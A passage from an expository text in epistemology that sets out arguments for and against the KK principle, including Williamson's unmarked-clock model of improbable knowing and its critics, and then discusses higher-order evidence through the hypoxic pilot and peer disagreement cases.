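A frame makes it easier to see what is going wrong. In the earlier example of three places in a row, a person can never rule out her own place or a neighbouring one. Call the places *x*, *y* and *z*:

```
x ------ y ------ z
```

Let *p* be the claim that she is not at *z*, represented by the set {*x*, *y*}. She knows *p* only at *x*. To know at *x* that she knows *p*, she would have to know *p* at every place she cannot rule out when she is at *x*. One of those places is *y*, where she does not know *p*. So at *x* she knows *p* without knowing that she knows it.

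If the three places are equally probable, as before, the evidential probability at *x* that she knows *p* is only 1/2. This is worse than merely failing to know that she knows, because her evidence supports "I know *p*" no more than "I don't know *p*".

A world *y* is accessible from a world *x* if a person in *x* leaves open that she is in *y*. Accessibility is transitive if, whenever *y* is accessible from *x* and *z* from *y*, *z* is also accessible from *x*. KK holds in a frame exactly when accessibility is transitive.

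- Suppose that accessibility is not transitive. Then there are worlds *x*, *y* and *z* such that *y* is accessible from *x* and *z* from *y*, but *z* is not accessible from *x*. Let *p* be the set of all worlds accessible from *x*. She knows *p* at *x*. She does not know *p* at *y*, because *z* is accessible from *y* and *p* is false at *z*. Since *y* is accessible from *x*, she does not know at *x* that she knows *p*, so KK fails.
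- Suppose that KK fails. Then at some world *x* she knows a claim *p* without knowing that she knows it. So there is a world *y*, accessible from *x*, at which she does not know *p*, and a world *z*, accessible from *y*, at which *p* is false. If *z* were accessible from *x*, she would not know *p* at *x*. So *z* is not accessible from *x*, and accessibility is not transitive.

The proof does not show which frames describe real people. In *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry*, Williamson suggests looking from a distance at a long line of people in order of height. Any two neighbours look equally tall, but the first person is visibly taller than the last. So there must be three people such that we can't tell the first from the second, or the second from the third, but can tell the first from the third. If worlds can be hard to tell apart in the same way, accessibility is not transitive.

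Williamson also gives a more general proof against KK that applies to frames of any complexity, not just simple ones like these. It concerns someone looking at a pointer on an unmarked circular dial. Suppose that she can rule out some positions for the pointer, but cannot tell her situation from one in which everything, including how the dial looks to her, is rotated by some tiny angle. Suppose also that no position is special, and that smaller rotations are never easier to detect than larger ones. If accessibility were transitive, tiny rotations would add up to large ones, and she could not rule out any position. To keep KK here, one has to say that she learns nothing about the pointer, that she can detect arbitrarily small rotations, or that some positions are special. Williamson finds the second option implausible because neither eyesight nor introspection is so precise.

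### Defences of KK

Robert Stalnaker and Daniel Greco defend KK by treating knowledge as information that a person receives under normal conditions. Suppose that under normal conditions Magoo has a certain visual impression only when he is looking at a tree at least 95 inches tall. The impression then carries the information that the tree is at least 95 inches tall, which puts him in a position to know it. Since he is in a position to know this in every normal situation in which he has the impression, the impression also carries the information that he is in a position to know it. He is therefore in a position to know that he is in a position to know that the tree is at least 95 inches tall. On the simplest version of the view, he knows nothing under abnormal conditions, so KK cannot fail there.

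Williamson replies that what counts as normal can vary. It is normal now for women to vote, but it was not two centuries ago. Normal lighting and air clarity can change too. If Magoo cannot tell exactly what is normal where he is, his impression could carry information about the tree without his being able to tell that it does.

Goodman and Salow (2021), in *Knowledge from Probability*, use normality without taking sides on KK. In their models, a person can rule out possibilities sufficiently less normal than her actual situation. They consider someone who will flip a fair coin until it lands heads. The longer the run of tails, the less normal it is, and with a threshold of 99% an observer believes beforehand that the coin will land heads within seven flips. What she *knows* depends on how many flips it will actually take and on which of two definitions of knowledge we use. One, in the spirit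 of Stalnaker, makes accessibility transitive, and the other follows Williamson in adding a margin for error.

| When the coin will first land heads | What she knows, if KK holds | What she knows, with a margin for error |
|---|---|---|
| Flip 1 | heads within 7 flips | heads within 7 flips |
| Flip 2 | heads within 7 flips | heads within 8 flips |
| Flip 7 | heads within 7 flips | heads within 13 flips |

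With a margin for error, KK fails when the coin will land heads on the first flip. The observer then knows that it will land heads within seven flips, but she does not know that she knows this, because she cannot rule out that it will take two flips, in which case she would know only that it will land heads within eight. The KK version avoids this failure, but it has the odd result that when the coin will take seven flips, she knows in advance that the seventh flip will land heads if it takes place, even though it will take place and the coin is fair. With a margin for error, she never has such knowledge about a flip that will take place. Goodman and Salow, in *Taking a chance on KK*, find an argument against KK from objective chance in the work of Dorr, Goodman and Hawthorne, who devised the coin example. A defender of KK needs to explain how anyone could know such a thing about a fair coin.

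Das and Salow instead start from how people find out what they know. When someone asks whether you believe there will be a third world war, you think about world affairs rather than yourself. Similarly, a person who wonders whether to take her address book on holiday may run through her friends' addresses and conclude that she knows them all. She is following the rule "if *p*, believe that you know *p*". Das and Salow say that a person *follows* this rule if she starts from knowledge that *p*, and merely *tries to follow* it if she starts from a belief that *p*. Anyone who follows the rule ends up with a true belief, because she does know *p*.

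The rule therefore resembles a deductive rule such as "if *p*, believe that *p* or *q*". Das and Salow argue that KK is about as plausible as closure and has the same exceptions. For example, someone may be able to dial a friend's number but unable to recall it in any other way. He cannot use this knowledge to infer that the number contains two sixes or that he knows the number.

Magoo's case poses a difficulty because, if the tree were 98 inches tall, he would try to follow the rule and falsely believe that he knew it was at least 95. Das and Salow answer that an error threatens a belief's safety only if the person would make it on the same basis. When the tree is 100 inches tall, Magoo's belief is based on following the rule, but if the tree were 98 inches tall, he would only be trying to follow it.

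They support this with an example about deduction. A woman sees a sheep in a field and infers that there is a sheep or a cow there. The sheep nearly escaped, and if it had, someone would have stopped her from looking and falsely told her that there was a sheep there. If the basis of her inference were merely trying to follow the deductive rule, this possible error would make her conclusion unsafe, although she plainly knows it. But we could avoid this result by including in the basis that she came to believe the premise by sight, not testimony. Magoo would then still be a counterexample to KK, because he relies on sight in both cases. Das and Salow reject this proposal because they think a belief's basis should help explain why the belief is true, and that the detail about sight is irrelevant to that explanation. This seems a weak reason to discount Magoo's possible error, since he would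 make it by looking at a tree and reasoning exactly as he actually does.

KK also seems to explain why some remarks sound absurd. Cohen and Comesaña give the example "Padua is in Italy, but I don't think I know that it is". If KK can fail, a person could apparently know that Padua is in Italy while doubting that she knows it. Williamson replies that the second half of the remark undermines the first by giving the audience a reason not to rely on it. He compares it with "Stand at attention! But I don't think I have the authority to command you", which sounds just as odd even though officers cannot always tell what authority they have.

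In *Abominable KK Failures*, Dorst answers with a remark that gives the audience no such reason: "Even if I don't know it, Padua is in Italy." Suppose Kim knows that Padua is in Italy but cannot know that she knows it, and suppose she is certain of exactly the things she can know. Then she is certain that Padua is in Italy but leaves open that she does not know it. Someone who is certain of a claim and leaves open a possibility should also be certain that the claim is true if the possibility is. So Kim is certain that even if she does not know it, Padua is in Italy. Since she is certain only of things she can know, she can know this conditional and ought to be able to say it.

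Dorst adds a bet that is called off if Kim knows that Padua is in Italy. If she does not know this, she wins one cent if Padua is in Italy and loses a dollar if it is not. Kim apparently ought to accept the bet, although she can win only if she lacks the knowledge that would justify accepting it.

Hawthorne and Isaacs (2023), in *Infelicitous Conditionals and KK*, reply that plausible heuristics explain why Dorst's conditionals sound wrong, whether or not KK is true. They also argue that his tools are poor at predicting which conditionals sound odd. Even if Dorst is right about these sentences, the evidence for KK is indirect, and a defender of KK still has to say what is wrong with the argument from Magoo.

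### KK and access to one's evidence

If E=K is true, KK and positive access are the same principle in a frame. A claim is then part of a person's evidence exactly when she knows it, so she knows that she knows it exactly when her evidence entails that it is part of her evidence. A successful defence of KK would therefore also establish positive access. Trust, Dorst's rule for deferring to one's evidence, requires positive access, so the defence would remove an obstacle to Trust as well.

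KK would not guarantee negative access. In the red wall example, KK holds in both the good case and the bad case, but negative access fails in the bad case.

Accessibility is transitive in the frame for the wall, but it isn't symmetric, because the good case is accessible from the bad case but not vice versa. In the frame for the three places in a row, it is symmetric but not transitive. When all evidence is true, transparent evidence requires accessibility to be both transitive and symmetric. Adding symmetry to KK would restore negative access, but then someone looking at a red wall in good light could not rule out that it was white.

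## The unmarked clock and improbable knowing

A person at the left of the row of three places knows that she is not at the right, although the probability on her evidence that she knows this is only 1/2. It can be far lower. Suppose that there are 99 middle places instead of one, that she cannot tell them apart, and that she cannot rule out any place when she is at one of them. When she is at the left, her evidence then leaves open 100 places, and the left is the only one where she knows that she is not at the right. So the probability that she knows it is 1/100, and adding more middle places would lower it further.

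This frame is consistent, but it does not describe anyone's real situation. Williamson could have used the examinee who thinks he is guessing. We can fill in that story so that his evidence makes it extremely improbable that he ever had history lessons or any other way of learning the answers. But internalists could again deny that he knows the answers, so Williamson wanted an argument from the structure of inexact perception, which would apply to anyone who learns something, but not everything, by looking.

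### The clock

His example is an unmarked dial with a single hand, which can point to any of many equally spaced positions. A viewer judges by eye, from some distance away, where the hand is pointing. She can tell widely separated positions apart but not neighbouring ones, and her ability to tell two positions apart depends only on the distance between them. Suppose she can rule out exactly the positions more than *h* steps from the hand's actual position. Her margin for error, *h*, is at least 1 because her eyesight is not perfect, but small enough that she learns something by looking.

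Each world *w* is a position of the hand. R(*w*), the set of positions that her evidence leaves open, contains *w* and the *h* positions on each side of it, for a total of 2*h* + 1. R(*w*) is also the strongest claim about the hand that she knows at *w*.

She knows this claim only at *w*. If she also knew it at some position *x*, every position in R(*x*) would belong to R(*w*). Both sets have 2*h* + 1 members, so they would be the same set, and since a stretch of the dial has only one midpoint, *x* would be *w*. Her evidence at *w* leaves open 2*h* + 1 equally probable positions, and she knows R(*w*) at exactly one of them, so the evidential probability that she knows it is 1/(2*h* + 1).

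Suppose the hand is an hour hand that moves in steps of one minute, it points to 4:00, and her margin is five minutes. She knows that the time on the dial is between 3:55 and 4:05. If the hand were at 4:01, she would know only that the time was between 3:56 and 4:06, so she could not rule out 4:06. If it were at 3:59, she could not rule out 3:54. Of the eleven positions she leaves open, 4:00 is therefore the only one at which she knows that the time is between 3:55 and 4:05. Other dials give other values. The simplest is Salow's version, which has 60 positions and a margin of one step.

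| Dial | Margin in steps | Positions left open | Probability that she knows R(*w*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 positions, margin of one position | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| One-minute steps, margin of five minutes | 5 | 11 | 1/11 |
| One-second steps, margin of five minutes | 300 | 601 | 1/601 |

Her eyesight is equally good in the last two rows, so the figure of 1/601 may partly reflect how exact the claim's limits are, but the probability stays low for a less exact claim. With one-second steps, she knows that the time is between 3:54 and 4:06 whenever the hand is within a minute of 4:00. This is true at 121 of the 601 positions, so the probability that she knows it is still only about 1/5. The probability reaches 1 only when the claim is widened to between 3:50 and 4:10, which she also knows that she knows. Improbable knowing therefore affects only the more precise things she knows about the hand.

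She can even know that the probability is low. On the dial with one-minute steps, the probability that she knows that the time is between 3:55 and 4:05 is 1/11 at every position where, for all she knows, it is 4:00, and 0 at every other position. Since the probability is at most 1/11 at every position, she knows this wherever the hand is, knows that she knows it, and so on without limit. But she cannot tell that the hand is at 4:00, the only position where she knows that the time is between 3:55 and 4:05.

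This is a problem for the view that evidence justifies believing any claim whose evidential probability is above some threshold below 1. With one-second steps, the evidential probability of "the time is between 3:55 and 4:05, and I don't know that it is" is 600/601. Yet it seems nobody could be justified in believing something of that form. A defender of the view could raise the threshold above 600/601, but with fine enough steps the probability would exceed the new threshold too.

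### What the viewer knows

Conee and Feldman (2011), in *Replies*, object to an earlier version of this argument. According to Williamson, they complain that he never states the claim the viewer is supposed to know, and they suppose that she would express it as "It is pointing somewhere in there", where "there" refers to whatever stretch of the dial marks the exact limits of her discrimination. On that reading the argument would fail, because the stretch would move with the hand and she could know that she knew the claim wherever the hand pointed.

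Williamson answers that the claim concerns fixed times, such as 3:55 and 4:05, and that he excludes words like "there" and "now" because they would let the viewer locate the hand without finding out where it is. Dutant and Rosenkranz (2019), in *Inexact knowledge 2.0*, offer a way to specify the relevant kind of knowledge without numerals. The viewer holds a second clock with marks around its edge and crosses out in red every mark that she thinks does not match the distant hand's position. She knows, in the relevant sense, that the hand is not at a given position if she has the visual knowledge needed to cross out the matching mark.

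Conee and Feldman also assume that positions look the same to her if she cannot tell them apart. The example doesn't require this. Two positions may look slightly different to her even if she cannot tell that they do, as two nearly identical shades of red may.

### Changing the assumptions

A stricter standard for knowledge makes improbable knowing more extreme on the clock, because it widens the margin and so leaves more positions open. If the viewer had to allow ten minutes on each side instead of five, the probability that she knew her strongest claim would fall from 1/11 to 1/21. A stricter standard avoids improbable knowing only if the margin covers the whole dial, and then she learns nothing by looking.

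Rejecting E=K does not help much either. Suppose that her knowledge has a margin of five minutes but her evidence has a margin of three. At 4:00, her evidence leaves open seven positions, and she knows that the time is between 3:55 and 4:05 at only one of them. The probability on her evidence that she knows this is therefore 1/7. As long as her evidence does not settle exactly where the hand is, finer steps will again make this probability as low as we like.

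The argument also applies to rational belief, which need not be true. Suppose the viewer knows that she is not suffering from an illusion and is limited only by her eyesight. Rational belief about the hand's position will then also have some margin, perhaps a narrower one than knowledge requires. The strongest claim that is rational for her to believe when the hand is at 4:00 would not be rational for her to believe if the hand were anywhere else. So it can be rational to believe a claim even though it is almost certain on one's evidence that believing it is not rational. Williamson calls this improbable rationality and extends the idea to actions.

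A critic could reply that a rational belief need only be true in *most* of the positions she leaves open, say eight out of eleven. Williamson then picks a claim that is true at exactly eight positions, all between 3:55 and 4:05 and including both ends. At 4:00 it is rational for her to believe this claim. If the hand were anywhere else, at least one end would lie outside her range, so the claim would be true at no more than seven of the positions she left open. The belief is therefore again rational at only one position. The claim is strange because it skips three times in the middle, but there is no obvious way to exclude it with a rule that only counts positions.

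A more realistic change is to let the viewer be unsure how good her eyesight is. For all she knows, her margin may be slightly less than five minutes, and with a smaller margin she could know that the time was between 3:55 and 4:05 even if the hand were at 4:01. This raises the probability that she knows it, but Williamson argues that it should not go much above 1/2. Let *q* be the probability that her margin is exactly five minutes, and consider the three possibilities:

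- Her margin is more than five minutes. Then she does not know the claim, because she leaves open a wider stretch of the dial than the claim covers.
- Her margin is exactly five minutes. Then the probability that she knows the claim is what it was before, which is less than 1/2.
- Her margin is less than five minutes. Then the probability that she knows the claim is at most 1.

If her margin is equally likely to be more or less than five minutes, each possibility has probability (1 − *q*)/2. The probability that she knows the claim is therefore at most (1 − *q*)/2 + *q*/2 = 1/2.

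It will often be far below that limit. Suppose her evidence leaves open margins of four, five and six minutes, all equally probable wherever the hand is. With eleven positions of the hand, this gives 33 possibilities. She knows the claim in three of the possibilities where the margin is four minutes, in one where it is five and in none where it is six. The probability that she knows it is therefore 4/33, or about 12%, compared with 9% when she was sure of her margin.

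### Real and apparent positions

The model so far leaves out how the clock looks to the viewer. Williamson adds this by treating each world as a pair of the hand's real position and its apparent position. For simplicity, he assumes that the viewer always knows exactly where the hand appears to be, although he considers this unrealistic. When the two positions match, she knows that the hand is within five minutes of its apparent position. When they differ, this margin grows by the difference. Her beliefs depend only on the apparent position, so she always believes that the hand is within five minutes of it.

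Suppose that the hand appears to her to be at 4:00 but is really at 4:03. She correctly believes that the time is between 3:55 and 4:05, but she knows only that it is between 3:52 and 4:08, because the three-minute error widens her margin to eight minutes. Her belief is justified in at least one sense, since she would have known the same claim if the appearance had been accurate. It is therefore a Gettier case, a justified true belief that is not knowledge, of the kind Edmund Gettier made famous in 1963. The model produces such cases without any special assumption, which Williamson takes as a sign that it is on the right track.

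The model also combines two patterns from separate earlier examples. KK fails, as in the row of three places, and the good and bad cases are asymmetric, as with the red wall. If the hand appears to be at 4:00 but is really at 4:10, she cannot rule out that it is at 4:00, whereas if it appears to be at 4:00 and really is, she can rule out 4:10.

Improbable knowing still occurs here. When the hand is at 4:00 and appears to be there, she leaves open eleven real positions. She knows that the time is between 3:55 and 4:05 only if the appearance is perfectly accurate, so the probability that she knows it is again 1/11. She believes neither that she knows it nor that she fails to know it. Williamson describes this as modesty and denies that it is irrational, because she knows everything she believes.

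Internalists who limit her evidence to appearances face a worse version of the problem. The appearance of a hand at 4:00 is compatible with any real position, so her evidence would leave open all 720 positions on the dial. If these are equally probable, the probability that she knows that the time is between 3:55 and 4:05 drops to 1/720. This probability would be higher if larger errors were less probable, but it would still be low on a dial with fine enough steps.

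### Letting appearances set the margin

Nagel (2012), in *Motivating Williamson's Model Gettier Cases*, identifies two assumptions behind this model: that a person does not know the exact value of a quantity even when it is exactly as it appears, and that she knows less as the gap between appearance and reality grows. Nagel finds that Williamson's stated reasons for these assumptions nearly restate them, and looks for better reasons in the safety condition on knowledge. For example, if it is 10 degrees and feels like 14, the belief that it is between 9 and 19 is true, but it would have been false if the day had been slightly colder.

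Nagel then imagines someone who knows that the temperature is never more than 5 degrees from how it feels to him. He believes only that it is within 5 degrees of how it feels, so his beliefs are never false. If the day had been slightly colder than the bottom of his range, it would have had to feel colder too, and his range would have moved down with it. The argument from safety therefore no longer gives an obvious reason to think that he knows less when the appearance is less accurate.

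Cohen and Comesaña (2013), in *Williamson on Gettier Cases and Epistemic Logic*, build a rival model in which appearances set the margin for ordinary observers as well. Whenever the hand appears to be at 4:00 and is really somewhere between 3:55 and 4:05, the viewer knows that it is between 3:55 and 4:05, however accurate the appearance is within that range. If the hand is outside the range, what she leaves open stretches only towards its real position. The two models differ as follows when the hand appears to be at 4:00:

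| Real position | What she knows, on Williamson's model | What she knows, on Cohen and Comesaña's model |
|---|---|---|
| 4:00 | 3:55 to 4:05 | 3:55 to 4:05 |
| 4:03 | 3:52 to 4:08 | 3:55 to 4:05 |
| 4:05 | 3:50 to 4:10 | 3:55 to 4:05 |
| 4:10 | 3:45 to 4:15 | 3:55 to 4:10 |

On the rival model, KK holds. When the hand really is at 4:00, in every case the viewer leaves open she knows that it is between 3:55 and 4:05. The probability that she knows this is therefore 1, and improbable knowing does not arise.

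Cohen and Comesaña support their model with an everyday example. I go outside, and it feels like 70 degrees. You ask how cold it is, and I say it is at least 65. A thermometer then shows that it is 69. On Williamson's model with a margin of 5 degrees, I did not know that it was at least 65, because my estimate was off by one degree and so I could not rule out 64. It seems harsh to deny that I knew this when my estimate was good.

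They also object that, in Williamson's model, a person can know a claim of the form "*p*, and I am almost certain that I do not know *p*". He answers with the same comparison to an officer's command that he used for the remark about Padua. In their second reply, *Williamson on Gettier Cases in Epistemic Logic and the Knowledge Norm* (2013), Cohen and Comesaña answer that these remarks also sound bad to people who reject his view that one should assert only what one knows. Their main worry, they add, is that someone could *know* such a thing, whether or not she says it.

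Cohen and Comesaña report that Williamson's main objection to their model is that it gives people what he calls cliff-edge knowledge. On that model, if the hand appears to be at 4:00 and is really at 4:05, the viewer knows that it is not at 4:06, although the difference is far too small for her to see. This is like knowing by eye that a tree 13.793 metres high is not 13.794 metres high. Williamson also cites Weatherson's principle that a poor measurement cannot give someone knowledge that a perfect one would not. A perfectly accurate look at a hand at 4:05 would not let the viewer know that it was not at 4:06, so it would be odd if an inaccurate look did.

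Cohen and Comesaña respond with the example of a thermometer that displays only a range, such as 58 to 62 degrees. It does not calculate the range from a more exact estimate. The real temperature is guaranteed to be in the range, and the middle is no more likely than the ends. They think a person can learn from this display that the temperature is not 57 when it is in fact 58. No other correct display would have been more accurate, so Weatherson's principle does not apply.

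They also raise their own objection to Williamson's model. On that model, someone looking at a tree that is and appears to be 30 metres tall may know that it is not 13.793 metres tall, but would not know this if the tree were a millimetre shorter and looked the same. They argue that any model must have either cliff-edge knowledge or knowledge that is fragile in this way.

Cliff-edge knowledge seems the harder consequence to accept in the case of eyesight. The thermometer gives knowledge at the edge of its range because it is guaranteed never to be wrong by more than that range allows, and so does the limit known to the man in Nagel's example. Eyesight has no such guarantee. Large errors are rarer than small ones, but if the hand can look five minutes away from where it is, it can presumably look six minutes away. A viewer at the edge of her range could therefore easily have had a false belief.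 Cohen and Comesaña concede that our senses probably do not work like the thermometer over a range such as 60 to 70 degrees, though they think our senses might do so over some smaller range.

Robert Stalnaker's version of the proposal ties a person's evidence to her best guess about where the hand is. The margin for error is the greatest distance between her best guess and the hand's real position under ordinary conditions. If she knows that margin and can tell what her best guess is, she can work out what her evidence is. Salow finds this version promising, and rejects the usual description of the clock partly because, if that description were right, someone could rig such a clock to gather evidence for whatever she wanted to believe.

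The proposal therefore works only if best guesses are easier to identify than appearances. Salow notes that we could run the clock argument again on the hand's position in a person's visual experience, since she is unlikely to be able to tell exactly what that is either. Guesses may be different, because a person has to pick one of a limited number of positions and can notice which one she picks. But she may not guess at all, and her evidence would then depend on what she would have guessed. Salow suggests that she could have found this out by guessing, though he calls his defence of the proposal a promissory note.

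Both models assume that a more accurate appearance never leaves a viewer knowing less. In *Getting Accurate about Knowledge*, Carter and Goldstein find that this assumption has a surprising drawback, since it implies that nobody can know that her own evidence is misleading.

### Knowing what one cannot rule out

Dutant and Rosenkranz raise a different objection to the original clock model without appearances. Someone who looks at a distant clock can usually point to several positions and know that she cannot rule them out. They call this pointed knowledge of inexactness and show that the original model excludes it.

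Take a dial with 60 positions, with the hand at 20 and a margin of five. The viewer cannot rule out 19. But for all she knows the hand is at 25, and if it were, she could rule out 19. So she does not know that she cannot rule out 19. Similar reasoning applies to every position except 20. The model therefore implies that if she knows that she cannot rule out a particular position, the hand must be there. This is implausible, and Dutant and Rosenkranz think it casts suspicion on using such models to argue against KK.

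Uncertainty about the margin does not solve the problem if the margin varies independently of the hand's position. She then cannot even know that she is unable to rule out 20, because for all she knows the hand is at 25 and her margin is only four. She needs knowledge that connects the margin to the position. If the hand looks to be around 20, she will naturally think that if it is really at 25, her eyesight is not very good today. Dutant and Rosenkranz therefore let the margin widen as the hand moves away from a central position. If the hand is at 20, she leaves open the positions from 15 to 25, and if it is at 25, she leaves open those from 10 to 30. Wherever it is, she cannot rule out any position from 15 to 25, so she can know of each of these positions that she cannot rule it out.

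Their objection succeeds against the original clock, but KK still fails in their new model. When the hand is at 20, she knows that it is between 15 and 25 but doesn't know that she knows this, because for all she knows, it is at 21 and she leaves open a wider range. One form of their model has the same structure as Williamson's model of real and apparent positions, so it gives the same probability of 1/11.

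Dutant and Rosenkranz reach this structure without mentioning appearances, so it can also be used for other kinds of estimate. Someone who looks at a full shopping cart can judge roughly what the goods cost, although it is not clear that the total price *appears* to her in any way. If a few expensive items were hidden at the bottom, she would know less about the highest price the total could be, but just as much about the lowest. For such cases, they offer a second form of the model in which the range widens in one direction only.

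### Many small risks of error

If improbable knowing is possible, it may explain a puzzle about deduction. A historian carefully checks 300 claims, and by ordinary standards she knows each of them. She infers that all 300 are true, and they are. It seems she should know this conclusion, since she deduced it from things she knows. But carefully checked claims are occasionally false, and among 300 it was almost inevitable that some would be. Many people conclude that she does not know that all 300 are true, and that competent deduction from what one knows does not always produce knowledge.

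Williamson suggests that she does know it, but that it is very improbable on her evidence that she does. He gives a model in which each claim has its own margin for error and is independent of the others. If the evidential probability that she knows any particular claim is 99%, the probability that she knows all 300 is 0.99^300, or about 5%. She still knows every one of them, so she knows that they are all true. He thinks we are tempted to deny this because we treat strong evidence that someone lacks knowledge as if it took the knowledge away.

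The model assumes that people know whatever follows from what they know, so it cannot prove that deduction preserves knowledge. Williamson uses it only to argue that cases like the historian's would look like counterexamples even if deduction always preserved knowledge. He leaves open how often misleading evidence destroys knowledge and how often it only makes it improbable that one knows.

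## Being rationally unsure what one's evidence supports

Someone who looks at an unmarked clock is unsure what her evidence supports because she cannot tell exactly what she has seen. People can also be unsure what their evidence supports when all of it is in front of them. Dorst imagines a student who solves a maths problem and gets 427. The terms of the problem entail that answer, and she has read them all. But she has hardly slept, and a teaching assistant mistakenly tells her that she is far off. It now seems reasonable for her to doubt whether her evidence supports 427.

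Dorst uses one notation for both kinds of doubt. He writes C for a person's actual credences and P for the credences her total evidence supports. P works like "the tallest person in the room", which picks out different people depending on who is there. So "P(*q*) = 0.7", like any other claim in a frame, has a probability of its own. If P(P(*q*) = 0.7) = 0.75, her evidence supports being 75% confident that it supports a credence of 0.7 in *q*. Her evidence supports higher-order uncertainty about *q* when P(P(*q*) = *t*) is below 1 for every number *t*. Many internalists think this never happens, because someone whose evidence supports a credence of 0.7 should always be certain that it does.

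### The hypoxic pilot

Hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen, can impair a pilot's reasoning without her noticing. In Dorst's version of a much-discussed example, a pilot has concluded that 10,000 feet is a safe altitude when she hears over the radio that there is a good chance she is hypoxic. If she is, her opinions may be slightly irrational. She knows that her total evidence, including this warning, supports a credence of either 0.7 or 0.6 that the altitude is safe. She is certain that her own credence is 0.7. Her evidence does support 0.7, but she cannot be sure that it does.

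The frame for this example has four worlds:

| World | Is the altitude safe? | Credence in "safe" that her evidence supports | Probability of this world if her evidence supports 0.7 | Probability of this world if her evidence supports 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | yes | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| *b* | yes | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| *c* | no | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| *d* | no | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Suppose she is in *a*. The altitude is safe in *a* and *b*, so the probability that it is safe is 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.7. But *b* and *d*, where her evidence supports 0.6 instead, have a combined probability of 0.25. She should therefore be only 75% confident that 0.7 is the right credence.

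If she learned which credence her evidence supported, her doubt would disappear. If she learned that it was 0.7, she could rule out *b* and *d*, and the probability that the altitude is safe would become 0.60/0.75 = 0.8. If she learned that it was 0.6, she could rule out *a* and *c*, and the probability would become 0.10/0.25 = 0.4. She would not adopt the 0.7 or 0.6 itself, because both were calculated with her doubt included. The original 0.7 is the average of 0.8 and 0.4, weighted by how probable each is: 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. In the worlds where her evidence supports 0.6, the two possibilities are equally probable, so the average is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

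Philosophers often divide the pilot's evidence into "first-order" evidence about the altitude and "higher-order" evidence about her own reasoning. Dorst finds this division confusing and speaks only of her total evidence, which supports opinions both about the altitude and about what that evidence itself supports. He can still make sense of what her first-order evidence supports, as the credence she should have once her doubts are gone. That credence is 0.8 if her reasoning about the altitude was good and 0.4 if it was bad.

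### Two senses of "should"

The frame shows that the pilot's uncertainty is consistent, but not that it is rational. An internalist can redescribe the example by distinguishing two senses of "should". The pilot should *ideally* think what a perfect reasoner with her evidence would think. What she should think *given her limits* also takes into account that she makes mistakes. The internalist says that, given her limits, she should be unsure what she should ideally think, but she can still be certain what she should think given her limits.

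Dorst answers that allowing for one's own limits is difficult too. The pilot may wonder whether she has lowered her confidence too much or too little. The internalist could then offer her the rule that she should have the credence she expects to be ideal, where an expectation is an average weighted by probability. She knows the rule and her own expectations, so it seems she can be certain what to think.

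Dorst replies that this rule is ambiguous. It could mean that her credence should be whatever she actually expects the ideal credence to be. This is false, because if she expected for no reason that a perfect reasoner would be certain of her safety, she ought to change that expectation, not become certain. Or it could mean only that her credence and her expectation should match. This is plausible, but it does not determine which expectation she should have. In the frame, which already satisfies this second version, her evidence supports an expectation of 0.7 in *a* and *c*, and 0.6 in *b* and *d*. Since she does not know which of these worlds she is in, she is still unsure what to think.

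### The argument from disagreement

This answer still lets internalists insist on principle that there must be some other way to describe such examples. Dorst thinks a single clear exception would defeat the principle, and he looks for one in disagreements between equally able people.

A judge and her colleague Judy have served on the same court for years and have just heard the same case. They have the same relevant evidence and the same standards of reasoning, and neither has any way to reach the truth except through the evidence. Each has formed an opinion about whether the defendant is liable, but they have not yet compared opinions. Dorst makes four assumptions:

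1. Shared evidence: the judge should be certain that the evidence supports the same credence for Judy as it does for her.
2. Possible disagreement: whatever credence the evidence supports, the judge should leave open that Judy's actual credence is lower.
3. Screening off: once the judge supposes that Judy's evidence supports a particular credence, Judy's actual credence tells her nothing more about whether the defendant is liable.
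4. Some movement: if the judge learns that Judy's credence is lower than the one the evidence supports, she should not simply keep the credence it supported before.

Suppose the judge should be certain that the evidence supports a credence of 0.7. By (1), she should also be certain that it supports 0.7 for Judy. By (2), she might learn that Judy's credence is below 0.7. But by (3), she would learn nothing about the defendant from this, since she was already certain what Judy ought to think. She would therefore keep her credence of 0.7, which contradicts (4). So she should not be certain what the evidence supports.

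An internalist can reject (4) and say that the judge should not move. Perhaps we expect her to move only because disagreements usually involve something else, such as a colleague having noticed something new. Whiting, in *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*, discusses a view that would justify standing firm. On this view, people always have enough grounds, available by reflection alone, for true beliefs about what rationality requires, and these grounds defeat misleading testimony. He doubts that fallible people always have such grounds, or that the grounds always outweigh the testimony.

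Dorst's main answer is a second example that does not require identical evidence. A juror has yet to discuss a trial with Pete, who is as clever and well informed as she is. She leaves open that their opinions will differ so much that one of them must have been irrational. If she learned that this had happened, she should be certain neither that Pete was the irrational one nor that she was. So she must already leave open both that her evidence supports her credence and that it doesn't. Since she knows what her credence is, she is unsure what her evidence supports.

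To resist this argument, an internalist would have to say that the juror should be certain whether she or Pete made the mistake. Dorst supposes that they have been through thousands of similar trials, and that each was at fault in half of their disagreements. It would be absurd for her to be certain that Pete is at fault this time just from learning that they disagree again. The jury is a better example than the judges because it relies on a fact about track records and not on a judgement about how far to move.

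### Certainty about one's total evidence

A more developed internalist reply lets people change their minds in response to doubts about their reasoning. In *Does Rationality Demand Higher-Order Certainty?*, Skipper proposes that a person should be certain what her total evidence supports but can be unsure what her first-order evidence supports. He describes Miss Modest, who has good evidence that she is more intelligent than average. She is evenly divided over whether this evidence supports a credence of 80% or 90%, so her credence is 85%. She then learns that most people overrate themselves. If she is now evenly divided between 20% and 30%, her credence should fall to 25%. She responds to the new information even though she was certain beforehand that her total evidence supported 85%.

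On this view, (3) is false in the judges' case. Judy's low credence can be a sign that the testimony and documents support less than the judge expected, even if the judge was certain what her total evidence supported. But the jury case remains a problem. If the juror reasoned well, on Skipper's view she should be certain that her credence was the one her total evidence supported. So when she learns that either she or Pete was irrational, she should be certain that it was Pete.

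Skipper also has to explain how anyone could be certain what her total evidence supports. Miss Modest may doubt whether she has corrected properly for her bias, then doubt whether she has corrected properly for *that* doubt, and so on without end. Skipper replies that her total evidence includes all her reasons for doubting herself, so no doubt should remain once she has taken them all into account. This requires the endless series of corrections to settle on a single value that her evidence makes certain. He calls this a conjecture and says he knows of no independent way to defend it.

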